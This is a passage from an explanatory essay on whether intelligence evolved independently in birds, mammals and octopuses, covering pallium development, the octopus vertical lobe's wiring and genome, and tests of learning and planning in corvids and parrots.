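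If neurons with different origins can become so similar within one chicken, a resemblance between an adult bird neuron and an adult mammal neuron is weak evidence of common ancestry. The result also suggests that a useful type of neuron can arise from more than one starting point, though it is only a limited example because both regions of the chicken's brain use the same genome.

### DNA switches compared by deep learning

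The third *Science* paper, *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium* (Hecker, Kempynck and colleagues, 2025), looked at the DNA that controls genes. An enhancer is a stretch of DNA that helps switch on a gene in particular kinds of cell. It contains short sequences where control proteins bind, and the combination of sequences differs between cell types. The researchers trained separate neural networks on data from humans, mice and chickens to predict which type of brain cell would use a given piece of DNA.

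The researchers then gave chicken DNA to the networks trained on mammals. These networks could identify the right cell type only if birds and mammals use similar combinations of sequences. They matched supporting cells, such as astrocytes, almost one to one, and also matched the main classes of inhibitory neuron. The sequence of one enhancer, within the gene *FOXP2*, is almost 95 percent identical in mice and chickens. When Hecker and colleagues attached it to a gene for a fluorescent protein and injected it into a mouse's brain, the protein appeared mainly in the striatum, as the networks had predicted. This fits the evidence that birds and mammals inherited the striatum, along with the rest of the basal ganglia, from a common ancestor.

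Excitatory neurons had diverged more, and most chicken types partly matched several mammalian ones. Neurons in the deep layers of the neocortex were most like those in the mesopallium, while neurons in the upper layers were most like those in the nidopallium and hyperpallium. If both matches reflect common ancestry, they support Karten, because much of the DVR would then have relatives in the neocortex. The match between the mesopallium and the deep layers is more secure, because Zaremba and colleagues also found it in embryos. The match between the nidopallium and the upper layers may instead reflect a shared function, because the chickens in this study were 15 days old, and by that age nidopallium and hyperpallium neurons have already become alike.

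### How independent the bird pallium is

Researchers still disagree about who was right. Maria Tosches, who studies brain development at Columbia University, told Quanta Magazine that Puelles was right. Güntürkün thought the results were closer to Karten's ideas, and Fernando García-Moreno, who led the work on chicks, mice and geckos, said that both had been right. Puelles's four zones are also disputed. Zaremba and colleagues found that the medial and ventral zones form one continuous region around the back of the chick's forebrain. A more recent study of reptiles, *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints*, describes a long-standing debate over how many zones there are and how they correspond across lineages.

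The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because all three *Science* papers support the inheritance of inhibitory neurons and found that most excitatory neurons in the neocortex and the DVR have diverged. Birds and mammals therefore seem to have evolved their sensory circuits separately, though with some of the same inherited cell types. This is good evidence that they did not inherit the whole circuit, but the part of learning that is hard to evolve could still depend on what they did inherit.

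None of the three papers examined a crow or a parrot, and none tested learning. The developmental evidence is strongest for circuits that process sights, sounds and touch. The claim in Quanta Magazine's headline that intelligence evolved twice also needs evidence about the regions used for planning and making decisions.

### The bird counterpart of the prefrontal cortex

The nidopallium caudolaterale is the best-studied of these regions. Its neurons sit in a cluster at the back of the DVR, outside the grid of layers and columns, but it has much the same connections as the mammalian prefrontal cortex. Both regions exchange signals with the areas that combine information from several senses and with those that prepare movements. Both also receive more dopamine fibres than any other part of the pallium, and these fibres can signal when an action has succeeded.

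Their neurons also behave similarly. Some neurons in the nidopallium caudolaterale respond to a category, such as "long" or "short", or to a number of items, including zero. Others respond to an abstract rule the bird is following. Some neurons stay more active while the bird has to remember something for a few seconds. In both monkeys and crows, recordings of groups of neurons show that this activity comes in short bursts, with a faster rhythm when the animal takes in something new and a slower one when it controls what it already holds in mind.

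Güntürkün and colleagues regard the bird nidopallium caudolaterale and the mammalian prefrontal cortex as convergent because they grow from different embryonic zones. Crocodiles also have a small nidopallium caudolaterale with a dense supply of dopamine fibres, so the region is probably older than birds. If so, crows and parrots both inherited it rather than evolving it separately.

Güntürkün and colleagues propose that four features may be needed for complex cognition and hard to replace with anything else:

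- a large number of associative neurons, which lie between the sensory and motor areas of the pallium
- an area that works like the prefrontal cortex
- a dense supply of dopamine fibres to the associative areas
- working memory based on rapidly changing patterns of activity

The first feature may help explain how ravens keep up with great apes despite having far fewer neurons. Crows have roughly as many associative neurons as a chimpanzee has neurons in its prefrontal cortex. Güntürkün and colleagues concede that this comparison leaves out the associative neurons chimpanzees have elsewhere. Crows also have twice as many associative neurons as ostriches, whose brains are two and a half times as large.

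The other features do less to explain why some birds are cleverer than others. Pigeons have a nidopallium caudolaterale with dopamine fibres, but they learn many tasks much more slowly than crows and are worse at applying a rule to new objects. These features may be necessary but not sufficient. It is also hard to show that they are necessary by comparing two lineages that started with similar brains. Birds and mammals both inherited dopamine neurons, for example, so both may use dopamine in their associative areas because it was available, even if another signal would have worked as well.

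Güntürkün and colleagues call their list speculative and say researchers need to test it in many more species. Comparing clever and less clever members of the same group, such as crows and other songbirds, would help show which features change with ability. An animal that learned flexibly without one of the four features would show that this feature can be replaced.

### A pathway that parrots enlarged

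Crows and parrots do not share every feature that might contribute to their intelligence. In primates, the cortex sends signals to the cerebellum through the pontine nuclei, a relay in the brainstem that grew as the cortex expanded. Birds have pontine nuclei and a second relay, the medial spiriform nucleus, which has no counterpart in mammals. *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit* compares the size of these structures across about 100 bird species. The medial spiriform nucleus, but not the pontine nuclei, is much larger in parrots than in other birds with brains of the same size.

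Parrots and primates therefore both evolved a stronger link between forebrain and cerebellum, but through different relays. Songbirds, which include crows, do not have an unusually large medial spiriform nucleus. If crows are typical of songbirds in this respect, birds can evolve high intelligence without enlarging this nucleus.

The pathway may have more to do with how parrots feed. Most parrots open hard-shelled fruits and seeds by closely coordinating the foot, tongue and beak, and the cerebellum helps control such movements. Gutiérrez-Ibáñez and colleagues think the pathway may also help with planning and tool use, but they measured the sizes of brain regions and did not test what happens when the relay is damaged or silenced. On present evidence, the pathway could help with problem-solving in general or serve a parrot's particular way of life. The second possibility would fit the costly-priors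 view better.

### Many solutions, or one solution reached repeatedly

In the University of the Basque Country's *Birds Have Developed Complex Brains Independently from Mammals* (2025), García-Moreno says that evolution has found "multiple solutions for building complex brains". The paper he led also argues that the need to function limits how different circuits can be. These claims are compatible because the first applies to cells and embryos and the second to finished circuits. Birds and mammals use different excitatory cells, which form in different places and in a different order, but their finished sensory circuits are much alike, with three stations arranged in repeating columns. There may be only one solution at the circuit level, which at least two lineages have reached through different development.

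García-Moreno compares this to the pyramids, which people in Egypt and South America built independently because a tall structure needs a wide base to be stable. On this account, birds and mammals have similar circuits because few other arrangements work as well. Some of the similarity may come from the need to economize on wiring. The large-scale network of the pigeon's pallium, for instance, has tightly linked clusters joined by a few well-connected hubs, like a mammal's. Güntürkün and colleagues note that many species have such networks, whether or not they are clever, because these networks allow fast communication over short paths.

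Memory may be an exception. In mammals, the hippocampus works with the cortex during sleep to store memories, and a direct connection to the prefrontal cortex helps retrieve them. Birds lack that connection, and brain scans of sleeping pigeons showed no activity in the hippocampus. Güntürkün and colleagues think birds may have evolved another way to store and retrieve memories. If so, at least this part of learning has more than one workable design, since birds that hide food have some of the best memories of any animal.

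How many workable designs exist is a separate matter from how much selection is needed to find one. A lock with six dials of ten digits each has a million possible codes. If only one code opens it, but each dial clicks at the right digit, a person can open it in at most 60 tries. If a thousand codes open it but the dials never click, random guessing will take about a thousand tries. Workable designs can be rare and still easy to reach if each step towards them brings some benefit.

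The pallium may have evolved through many intermediate stages that each helped the animal, though nobody has reconstructed them. A slightly better connection between the thalamus and the pallium could sharpen vision, and a few more associative neurons could improve a decision, long before the whole circuit was in place. Such stages would favour the many-routes view even if all the routes led to similar circuits.

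Birds and mammals also started with similar brains. They inherited the same inhibitory neurons and basal ganglia and much of the same hippocampus, which may have made one kind of circuit easier to evolve than others that would have worked equally well. Two lineages that started out so similar can't show how many designs are possible for brains in general. Tosches told Quanta Magazine that outside the vertebrates "it's a wild west", and she suspects that the limits she sees among vertebrates don't apply there.

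## How far the octopus learning system is a separate invention

Octopuses are the most independent case of flexible problem-solving biologists can study, because they are only distantly related to vertebrates. The vertical lobe, the part of the brain most important for learning and memory, has about 25 million neurons, roughly half the central brain's total, compared with about 40 million in the human hippocampus. Biologists now know enough about the lobe's wiring and genes to ask which parts octopuses inherited and which evolved within their own lineage.

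### The path of a signal through the lobe

J. Z. Young and E. G. Gray worked out the general plan of the octopus's vertical lobe in the 1960s and 1970s, but they could not follow individual fibres from one cell to the next. Bidel, Meirovitch and colleagues (2023) did this for a small piece of one octopus's lobe in *Connectomics of the Octopus vulgaris vertical lobe*. They cut the tissue into 892 slices, each 30 nanometres thick, imaged them with an electron microscope and traced 516 cells and fibres.

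Visual signals enter the vertical lobe through about 1.8 million fibres from the neighbouring superior frontal lobe. Each fibre connects to several simple amacrine cells, tiny neurons with one unbranched fibre each. The lobe has about 22 million of these cells, or about 12 for every input fibre. A swelling on the input fibre sits in a hollow, called a palm, on the amacrine cell. Nearly all simple amacrine cells receive no other input.

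The connection can strengthen with use. When the connection is very active, the amacrine cell makes nitric oxide, a gas that diffuses back into the input fibre and makes it release more glutamate, the chemical that carries the signal across. Nitric oxide also reactivates the enzyme that produces it, so the change can last. Bidel and colleagues think the palm keeps most of the gas near the connection that produced it, so that inactive connections don't strengthen too.

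The input fibres also connect to complex amacrine cells, which are larger and have many branches. The lobe has only about 400,000 of them, but each receives dozens to hundreds of inputs from these fibres and from simple amacrine cells. The complex cells are probably inhibitory, because they seem to contain GABA, a chemical that usually inhibits other neurons, and because stimulating the input fibres excites some output cells and then shortly afterwards inhibits them. Bidel and colleagues suggest that the complex cells track overall activity and subtract it from the signal. An octopus could then recognise the same scene in bright or dim light.

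Both kinds of amacrine cell send signals to the output cells, which Young estimated to number about 65,000. On one short stretch of an output cell's branches, Bidel and colleagues found connections from 160 simple cells and only six complex ones. Signals travel almost entirely in one direction, with fewer loops than chance would produce.

The vertical lobe's output cells are inhibitory. In the researchers' model, an octopus has an innate tendency to attack, which the lobe can suppress. If attacking a target brings an electric shock, the connections for that target's features strengthen, and after about ten trials the lobe's output is strong enough to stop the attack. The tendency to attack is a prior, so in this task the lobe only has to learn when to override it.

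In a second paper, *Cellular and synaptic organization of the Octopus vertical lobe*, Bidel, Meirovitch and colleagues (2025) found that one subtype of complex cell gets 79 percent of its inputs in the entry layer from the input fibres, while another gets 63 percent from simple amacrine cells. If only the connections onto the simple cells strengthen with learning, the first subtype would track what the octopus sees and the second would also track what it has learned. They also found what may be immature neurons, which suggests that the lobe keeps adding cells in adulthood, but they have not shown that these cells help the octopus learn.

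These findings come from less than a ten-thousandth of one animal's lobe. However, a smaller sample from another part of the same lobe had the same main connections, and earlier recordings from all five of the lobe's sections gave similar results. The basic circuit therefore probably repeats throughout the lobe. This may ease the storage problem Zador described, because the genome would only have to specify one small unit and how to repeat it.

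### Evidence that the lobe serves learning

Wiring alone can't show what a circuit does. Young and his colleagues removed parts of octopuses' brains and then tested the animals. Shigeno and colleagues describe how this work linked the vertical and frontal lobes to visual and tactile memory. But removing a whole lobe can affect behaviour in many ways, so these experiments could not show how each lobe contributes to memory.

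In *A Learning and Memory Area in the Octopus Brain*, Hochner, Brown and colleagues recorded electrical activity in slices of the vertical lobe to look for a mechanism of learning. They found long-term potentiation, a lasting increase in the strength of connections between neurons after intense activity. Neuroscientists already knew this process from the mammalian hippocampus and regard it as a likely basis of memory.

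Shomrat, Zarrella and colleagues (2008) tested whether living octopuses need this process in *The Octopus Vertical Lobe Modulates Short-Term Learning Rate*. They stimulated the lobe in some animals until its connections could strengthen no further, and in others they cut the fibres that bring signals into it. They then trained the octopuses not to attack a target. The stimulated animals learned faster than normal and those with cut fibres learned more slowly, but both groups remembered the lesson poorly the next day.

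The difference in learning speed is hard to interpret. If the lobe's output restrains attack, stimulation could have made the octopuses more reluctant to attack anything, and cutting the fibres could have made them less reluctant. The poor recall on the second day is stronger evidence, because a general change in willingness to attack should have pushed the two groups' scores in opposite directions, yet both did worse. This suggests that forming a lasting memory requires connections that are intact and still able to strengthen.

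The octopuses with cut fibres could still learn, so other parts of the brain must be able to support some learning in the short term. Bidel and colleagues note in their later paper that researchers believe long-term memories are stored outside the vertical lobe. The lobe therefore seems to help form memories, much as the hippocampus does in mammals, but it is only one part of the octopus's learning system.

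### How a fan-out fan-in network separates memories

A fan-out fan-in network spreads signals from a modest number of inputs across many small cells, then brings them together on a few output cells. In the usual version, each small cell combines several inputs, which helps an animal learn about one thing without confusing it with something similar.

Suppose an animal has ten input fibres and every scene activates five of them. Scene A activates fibres 1 to 5 and scene B activates fibres 2 to 6, so they share four. If the fibres connected directly to an output cell, and learning about scene A strengthened each active connection by one unit, scene A would raise the output by 5 more units than before and scene B by 4 more. An animal that got a shock in scene A would then avoid scene B almost as strongly as scene A.

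Adding a layer of small cells between the fibres and the output cell, with one cell for each possible set of three fibres, reduces the overlap between the scenes from 80 percent to 40 percent. There are 120 such sets. Each cell responds only when all three of its fibres are active, so each scene activates 10 cells, and the two scenes have only 4 of these in common. If learning about scene A strengthens the connections from its 10 cells to the output cell, scene A raises the output by 10 units and scene B raises it by only 4.

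This separation also makes the animal less likely to avoid scene B without a further lesson, even if B is dangerous too. The number of inputs each small cell combines is therefore a kind of prior about how far to generalise from one experience. This prior is broad because it can apply to sights, smells or anything else the inputs represent.

The octopus's simple amacrine cells don't fit this explanation, because each has only one input. With 12 cells for each fibre, each scene would activate 60 cells and the scenes would share 48, so the overlap would still be 80 percent. The cells also respond in proportion to their input. Bidel and colleagues point out that these cells look redundant except as places where each input can be made stronger.

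Bidel and colleagues suggest that the combining happens at the next stage. The fibres of several hundred simple amacrine cells and a few complex ones bundle together and converge on the same part of an output cell. They call this group an association module and think it may function like one combining cell in other animals. For this to work, some part of the module must respond disproportionately when many of its inputs are active together, because simple addition would leave the overlap unchanged. The proposal is still a hypothesis, based mostly on the wiring.

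The complex cells may help too. In the example, suppose that each active simple cell adds one unit to the output and that inhibition subtracts 45 units from both totals. Scene A's total falls from 60 to 15 and scene B's from 48 to 3. The gap is still 12 units, but scene A could now stop an attack while scene B has almost no effect. The superior frontal lobe may also combine visual features before the signals reach the vertical lobe, which would then have less mixing to do.

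### Comparison with the mushroom body and the cerebellum

Young noticed that the vertical lobe's wiring resembles that of the insect mushroom body, which has small neurons called Kenyon cells. The vertebrate cerebellum has a similar layout, in which small granule cells spread signals out and large Purkinje cells gather them.

| Feature | Octopus vertical lobe | Fly mushroom body | Vertebrate cerebellum |
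|---|---|---|---|
| Small cells in the middle layer | About 22 million simple amacrine cells | About 2,000 Kenyon cells | Granule cells, numbering tens of billions in humans |
| Inputs to each small cell | One | About six | About four |
| Best-known site of learning | Connections onto the small cells | Connections from the small cells to the output cells | Connections from the small cells to the output cells |

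All three circuits spread signals out and gather them again, and some of their connections change with experience. The octopus circuit is unusual because its simple amacrine cells each receive only one input, which Bidel and colleagues call unprecedented for a circuit that forms memories. These cells also seem to pass on their signals without firing the electrical spikes that Kenyon cells use. If octopuses, insects and vertebrates inherited one finished circuit, it has changed a great deal since.

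Cuttlefish are a useful comparison because they are much more closely related to octopuses than birds or mammals are. *Alternative Sites of Synaptic Plasticity* compares the two animals and reports that their vertical lobes contain the same three basic types of neuron in the same arrangement. But in octopuses learning changes the connections onto the small cells, while in cuttlefish it changes the connections from the small cells to the output cells. This may make little difference to what the network can learn. If a small cell responds in proportion to its input, doubling the strength of the connection onto it has the same effect on the output as doubling the strength of the connection from it.

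Natural selection therefore seems to have preserved the layout, or what it computes, more strictly than where the changes occur. *The vertical lobe of cephalopods* (2015), a review, reaches a similar conclusion from a wider comparison, treating the fan-out fan-in layout as convergent in cephalopods, insects and mammals, while the chemical signals and the means of strengthening connections vary widely. Byrnes likewise judged the resemblance between the mushroom body and the cerebellum to be almost certainly convergent. If that is right, the octopus circuit is at least a third origin, which is good evidence that this kind of circuit can evolve from different starting points.

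Comparisons among cephalopods also suggest that the lobe evolved within the group. *Nautilus*, a shelled cephalopod whose lineage split off before octopuses and squid separated, has band-like regions where octopuses and cuttlefish have distinct, enlarged lobes. Shigeno and colleagues describe the matching of cell types between *Nautilus* and other cephalopods as controversial. The ancestors of *Nautilus* could have lost a more complex structure, but the simpler explanation is that the lobes gradually enlarged in the octopus and squid lineage.

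Octopuses may have evolved two circuits that resemble the cerebellum. The vertical lobe has a similar broad layout, but Shigeno and colleagues identify the peduncle lobe as the closest counterpart. It has long parallel fibres like those of the cerebellum and receives signals from the eyes and balance organs. It also seems to do a similar job, since damage to it affects movement.

Some of the vertical lobe's components are much older than its layout. *Serotonin is a facilitatory neuromodulator of synaptic transmission*, by Shomrat, Feinstein and colleagues, describes how serotonin strengthens signals in the lobe and promotes lasting changes. Serotonin also strengthens connections in a defensive reflex of the sea slug *Aplysia*, another mollusc, whose nervous system is far simpler. Octopuses probably inherited this use of serotonin and incorporated it into a new circuit.

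Octopuses and vertebrates could have inherited long-term potentiation from a common ancestor or evolved it separately. The textbook form in the mammalian hippocampus depends on NMDA receptors on the receiving cell, which the octopus form doesn't need. But some connections in the hippocampus also strengthen without NMDA receptors, through changes in the sending fibre. Vertebrates and octopuses may therefore have inherited a general ability to change how much transmitter a connection releases, then evolved different ways of controlling it.

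### What the octopus genome adds

Large changes in the genome might indicate how much invention a complex brain required. Albertin, Simakov and colleagues sequenced the genome of the California two-spot octopus (*The octopus genome and the evolution of cephalopod neural and morphological novelties*, 2015). Biologists had suspected that cephalopods once duplicated their whole genome, as early vertebrates did, but the team found no sign of it. The genes that control development and communication between neurons are mostly similar in number to those of other molluscs and related worms.

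Two gene families are much larger in the octopus than in related invertebrates. The octopus has 168 genes for protocadherins, proteins that help neurons recognise one another and form the right connections, while a limpet, an oyster and a marine worm have between 17 and 25. It also has nearly 1,800 C2H2 zinc-finger genes, many of which probably control other genes. Related invertebrates have 200 to 400, and most mammals have 500 to 700.

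Vertebrates also have many protocadherins, but evolved this variety separately. Vertebrates splice different beginnings onto shared endings, whereas octopuses and squid duplicated whole genes, as Albertin, Medina-Ruiz and colleagues (2022) explain in *Genome and transcriptome mechanisms driving cephalopod evolution*. The first genome study suggested that even octopuses and squid had enlarged the family independently of each other. The later study found the main clusters on matching chromosomes, so their common ancestor may have had a smaller cluster that each lineage later expanded and modified.

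If large brains need many molecular labels to wire correctly, selection could have favoured extra protocadherins in both vertebrates and cephalopods. But fruit flies have lost these genes and still have mushroom bodies, which are fan-out fan-in circuits, so protocadherins can't be essential for that kind of circuit. They may matter more, though, in a brain with millions of neurons than in a fly's.

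The octopus genome has also gained many microRNAs, short molecules that reduce how much protein a cell makes from particular genes. In *MicroRNAs are deeply linked to the emergence of the complex octopus brain*, Zolotarov, Fromm and colleagues (2022) identified 90 microRNA families that arose in the octopus lineage after it split from the oyster lineage. Oysters gained only five in the same period. Of the 90, 12 also occur in *Nautilus*, 43 are shared only by octopuses and squid, and 35 were found only in octopuses.

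Of the 43 microRNA families that octopuses share only with squid, 34 are most active in nervous tissue. The sites where the new microRNAs bind have also changed less between two octopus species than chance would predict, which suggests that selection has preserved these sites because they do something useful. Zolotarov and colleagues found comparable increases in the number of microRNA families only in vertebrates, and propose that microRNAs may be necessary for complex brains.

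Two lineages are limited evidence for such a strong conclusion. Octopuses and vertebrates also differ from most animals in body size and in many organs, and the study did not test whether removing any of the new microRNAs impairs learning. A later review, *miRNA regulation in brain tissue space*, describes the link with neural complexity as a correlation. The microRNAs are good evidence that octopus brains involve new gene regulation, but they could help to build large nervous systems in general rather than the learning circuit specifically.

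### Do the lobe's cells descend from an ancestral learning cell?

Comparing cell types tests more directly whether the vertical lobe shares an origin with the mushroom body. In *Cell type diversity in a developing octopus brain* (2022), Styfhals, Zolotarov and colleagues measured gene activity in about 17,000 cells from the brains of day-old octopuses. They sorted many of these cells into 42 types and looked for similar cells in flies and mice. Most octopus types had no match in either animal, but the vertical lobe's amacrine cells resembled one kind of Kenyon cell.

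Part of this resemblance comes from genes that many animals use to form memories. The genes that control a cell's identity are more informative. The octopus cells share four of these with Kenyon cells, including *mef2* and *zfh2*. They also use *arx*, which marks the young mushroom body in the ragworm *Platynereis*. Some of the same genes are therefore active in the vertical lobe, as the earlier comparison between ragworms and vertebrates would predict.

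The amacrine cells did not show the usual activity of several other genes typical of Kenyon cells. Styfhals and colleagues also did not detect *PAX6* or three other genes that are commonly active in the front of the brain in ragworms and vertebrates. Some of these genes may have been active earlier in development, since the octopuses had already hatched. The researchers leave open whether the similarity comes from an ancestral cell type or from convergence.

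The common ancestor may have had a simple neuron that changed with experience, which octopuses and insects separately multiplied and arranged into a fan-out fan-in network. This would explain both the matches and the gaps. The circuits would then be convergent, but built from cells with a shared ancestry, an example of deep homology. Unrelated neurons may instead have begun to use the same genes because they did similar work. The chicken neurons that become alike after hatching, despite their different origins, show that gene activity in mature cells can mislead about their origins.

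On either explanation, the octopus weakens the claim that flexible learning depends on a circuit inherited from early vertebrates. However, whatever was hard to evolve could still have come from a much earlier ancestor that octopuses and vertebrates shared.

### Beyond associative memory

Shigeno and colleagues call the vertical lobe system the best candidate for a molluscan counterpart of the pallium, based mainly on its role in memory and its general organisation. But besides forming associations, the pallium handles perception, movement and decisions.

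Octopuses seem to divide the pallium's other functions among several parts of the nervous system. The optic lobes process vision and store visual memories, the inferior frontal lobe handles learning by touch, and the basal lobes direct movement. When researchers stimulated the octopus's higher motor centres, they found no map of the body like the one in the mammalian motor cortex. Octopuses may therefore organise complex behaviour differently, but the absence of a map doesn't show how.

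Recordings from living animals don't yet fill this gap. Ponte and colleagues describe bursts of activity around the vertical lobe that can last tens of seconds and are more frequent when the animal is resting. The lobe stays active without an immediate task, but the recordings don't show what the activity represents. They are far less specific than recordings from single neurons in crows.

The evidence that octopuses evolved associative memory separately is strong, because their memory circuit differs from those of insects and vertebrates in its cells, its connections and probably its origin. The evidence that they separately evolved the wider functions of the vertebrate pallium is weaker, because it comes mostly from what octopuses can do rather than from identified circuits. If octopuses can plan or apply a general rule, those abilities may depend on other lobes, or on several lobes working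 together, whose wiring is much less well known.

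## Whether these animals learn generally or have specialised skills

Crows, parrots, apes and octopuses support the argument from convergence only if they evolved the same ability, rather than separate skills that look alike. A jay that remembers where it hid its food and an octopus that opens a jar could each be using a specialised skill. Unfamiliar tasks help distinguish general learning from specialised skills, especially when several species take the same test.

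### One memory test for crows and monkeys

Working memory holds information for a few seconds while an animal uses it. In *Crows Rival Monkeys in Cognitive Capacity*, Balakhonov and Rose (2017) gave two hand-raised carrion crows nearly the same working memory test that two monkeys had taken. A crow saw two to five coloured squares on a screen. The squares vanished, then returned with one colour changed, and the crow earned a reward for pecking the changed square. The crows were right about 95 percent of the time with two squares, 82 percent with three, 76 percent with four and 57 percent with five. Balakhonov and Rose put the crows' limit at about four items, as in the monkeys.

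The limit also worked similarly in crows and monkeys. When the target was the only square on its side of the screen, the crows scored 96 percent. With three squares on that side, they scored 58 percent. Squares on the other side affected the crows' scores much less, and the monkeys' scores hardly at all. In both species, each half of the brain seems to have its own small memory store.

Coloured squares on a screen resemble nothing in a wild crow's life, so this result is hard to explain as a narrow adaptation. But it shows how much a crow can hold in mind, not how quickly it learns. The four animals had similar capacities, but none showed signs of learning from unusually few examples. The crows needed about ten months of training, roughly as long as the monkeys.

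### Ravens, apes and parrots on a wider set of tests

In *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, Simone Pika and colleagues gave eight hand-raised ravens 15 kinds of task, including following food hidden under moving cups, choosing the larger of two amounts, working out from a rattling sound which cup was full, and following a person's gaze. They tested the birds four times between the ages of 4 and 16 months, although one dropped out early. They then compared the ravens' scores with those that Esther Herrmann and colleagues had published in 2007 for chimpanzees and orangutans.

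The ravens scored about as well as the apes on quantities and on reading a person's intentions, slightly lower on cause and effect and on communication, and clearly lower on keeping track of locations. The test of whether the species differed in their pattern of strengths gave a P value of 0.059, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, though the paper calls it significant. Because only eight ravens were tested, the similar scores in other areas are also weak evidence that no difference exists.

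A bigger difficulty is that the tests may not separate clever animals from less clever ones. Researchers designed them to compare apes with human toddlers. When another team gave them to macaques and baboons, the monkeys scored much like the apes, so we can't learn much from these tests about how close ravens come to apes. This may partly explain why ravens seemed to match great apes with less than a tenth as many neurons.

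Four species of parrot did far worse on a similar set of tests, scoring around chance on every group of tasks. Since parrots do well in many other experiments, Pika's team suspects that upbringing made the difference. The two people who tested the ravens had raised them by hand, while the parrots' testers had not raised the parrots.

The ravens' poor spatial scores are also odd, because ravens hide food and find it again. If their skills were specialised, they should have done best on the spatial tasks. Pika's team suggests that the ravens may have seen the experimenter as a rival for the food. If so, their scores are a poor guide to how general their learning is.

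### Tool use by birds that rarely need tools

New Caledonian crows develop basic tool use without a tutor, so their skill with sticks may depend heavily on a narrow built-in prior. Rooks are a better test of general learning because they don't seem to use tools in the wild. In 2009 Christopher Bird and Nathan Emery gave four captive rooks a tube containing a platform that collapsed and released a worm if something heavy fell on it. The rooks first learned this by nudging in stones that lay at the edge of the tube. They then fetched stones from the ground, chose sizes that fitted the tube and used sticks in place of stones. They also bent straight wire into hooks to lift a small bucket of food. Bird and Emery concluded that understanding tools may be a general ability and not an adaptation of tool-using species.

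Johan Lind, a biologist at Stockholm University, and two colleagues replied that the rooks' training could have shaped the behaviour step by step. A similar dispute followed experiments in which corvids dropped stones into a tube of water to raise floating food. Stefano Ghirlanda and Lind reviewed these experiments in 2017 and found trial-and-error learning but no sign that the birds understood why dropping stones worked. Hennefield and colleagues reached the same conclusion in a 2018 meta-analysis.

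Rooks also hide food, and pushing a stone into a tube resembles pushing a nut into the soil. The task was therefore less unfamiliar to the rooks than it looks, although a general learner could have put that movement to a new use.

Goffin's cockatoos, small white parrots from Indonesia, are a clearer test because they neither hide food nor build stick nests. In 2012 Alice Auersperg and colleagues described one captive male, Figaro, who bit long splinters from a wooden beam and used them to rake in nuts from outside his cage. They later let six cockatoos watch Figaro use a tool, while six others watched hidden magnets move the tool or the nut. Three birds in the first group, all males, learned to get nuts with a stick, and none in the second group did. The successful birds developed a faster flicking technique instead of copying Figaro's raking movement.

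This is good evidence of flexible learning in a few individuals, but it doesn't show that cockatoos lack relevant priors. They are very curious and handle almost anything they find, and these broad priors would help with many problems. Some cockatoos also use tools in nature. In 2021 researchers reported that two of 15 wild-caught cockatoos made several kinds of wooden tool to open a fruit stone, which suggests that some wild birds invent or learn this skill but most never do.

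### Ravens that choose an object for later use

Planning is a harder case because it seems to require an animal to act on something it can't currently perceive. Several jays plan where to store food, but they depend on stored food, so this could be a specialised skill. In *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering* (2017), Kabadayi and Osvath tried to avoid this problem by using tasks that ravens don't face in the wild.

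Five hand-raised ravens took part, four in each of two conditions. In one condition the birds learned to drop a stone into a box to release food, and in the other they learned to trade a bottle cap with a person for food. Later, in a different place, each raven chose from a tray that held the useful object and three useless ones. The box or the trading partner appeared only after a delay. In some experiments the tray also held a small piece of food that the raven could eat at once.

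The table lists the experiments in the order in which the ravens took them, and shows how often they picked the useful object.

| Delay before the object could be used | Small food reward on the tray | Picked the stone | Picked the bottle cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | No | 89% | 99% |
| 15 minutes | Yes | 74% | 73% |
| 17 hours | No | 94% | 100% |
| None | Yes | 100% | 100% |

Kabadayi and Osvath stress that every raven picked the useful object on its first trial in each condition, before it could have learned that saving an object brings a reward. They also point out that the ravens resisted the food reward more often when they could use the object straight away, which suggests that they took the delay into account and did not simply like the object. Apes had succeeded in similar experiments and monkeys had failed. Kabadayi and Osvath conclude that ravens and apes evolved planning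 independently.

### How a learner without foresight can pass the test

Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, showed that associative learning could produce much the same choices. The central idea is conditioned reinforcement, in which something that regularly comes before a reward becomes rewarding itself. For example, if a trainer clicks before giving a dog each treat, the dog will eventually work for the click.

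Suppose an animal in situation S performs behaviour B and then finds itself in situation S′. Lind's simulated animal stores two kinds of value. One, v, is the learned value of doing B in S. The other, w, is the learned value of being in a situation at all. Some situations, such as having food, also have an inborn value, u. After each step, the animal updates both memories:

change in v(S, B) = α × [u(S′) + w(S′) − v(S, B)]

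change in w(S) = α × [u(S′) + w(S′) − w(S)]

The learning rate, α, sets how far each value moves towards what the animal has just experienced. The animal chooses each behaviour with a probability proportional to exp(β × v), where v is the behaviour's value. If β is zero, the animal chooses at random, and if β is large, it nearly always picks the behaviour with the highest value.

Lind set α at 0.2, β at 1 and the inborn value of the good food at 6. A raven learning to trade bottle caps takes a cap and meets the person, then hands over the cap and gets the food. Over repeated trades, value spreads backwards from the food to meeting the person, and then to the cap. If w starts at zero, the first trade raises the value of meeting the person to 0.2 × 6, or 1.2. The cap gains nothing on that trade, because meeting the person was still worth nothing when the raven took it. On the second trade,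 the cap leads to a meeting worth 1.2, so the cap's own value rises to 0.24, and on the third it reaches 0.62.

After 35 practice trades, the number the real ravens had, the simulated raven's value for taking the cap is almost 6. Lind assumed that the ravens had also handled the useless objects five times without reward, which lowers the value of taking one from 1 to about 0.33. When the simulated raven faces one cap and three useless objects on its first test trial, it picks the cap about 99 percent of the time, without representing the future. The real ravens picked the cap 143 times out of 144.

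Lind ran 500 simulated animals through each stage of the raven study and of an earlier study of bonobos and orangutans by Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call. The simulations reproduced the main results of both, including the ravens' higher scores. The apes had received less practice and had no chance to learn beforehand that the other objects were useless, so the ravens' higher scores may not reflect any difference between ravens and apes.

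Lind also has an explanation for the effect of delay. In the experiments with a delay, a raven that chose correctly got its food only at a later step, so only every second correct choice brought food. In the last experiment, every correct choice brought food, and by then the ravens had also had the most practice.

When Lind removed w, so that only an immediate reward could strengthen a behaviour, the simulated animals never learned to prefer the useful object and increasingly took the small piece of food. Ruling out this simplest kind of associative learning therefore does not rule out associative learning in general.

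### Replies to the deflationary account

Lind's model does not fit the ravens' behaviour perfectly. When the small food reward was on the tray, the simulated ravens almost never took it in the trading condition, whereas the real ones took it in about a quarter of trials. Lind set the value of the small reward at 2 and that of the better food at 6, but nobody had measured how strongly the ravens preferred the better food. A different value might make the simulation match the real ravens, which also means that the model can fit a range of results.

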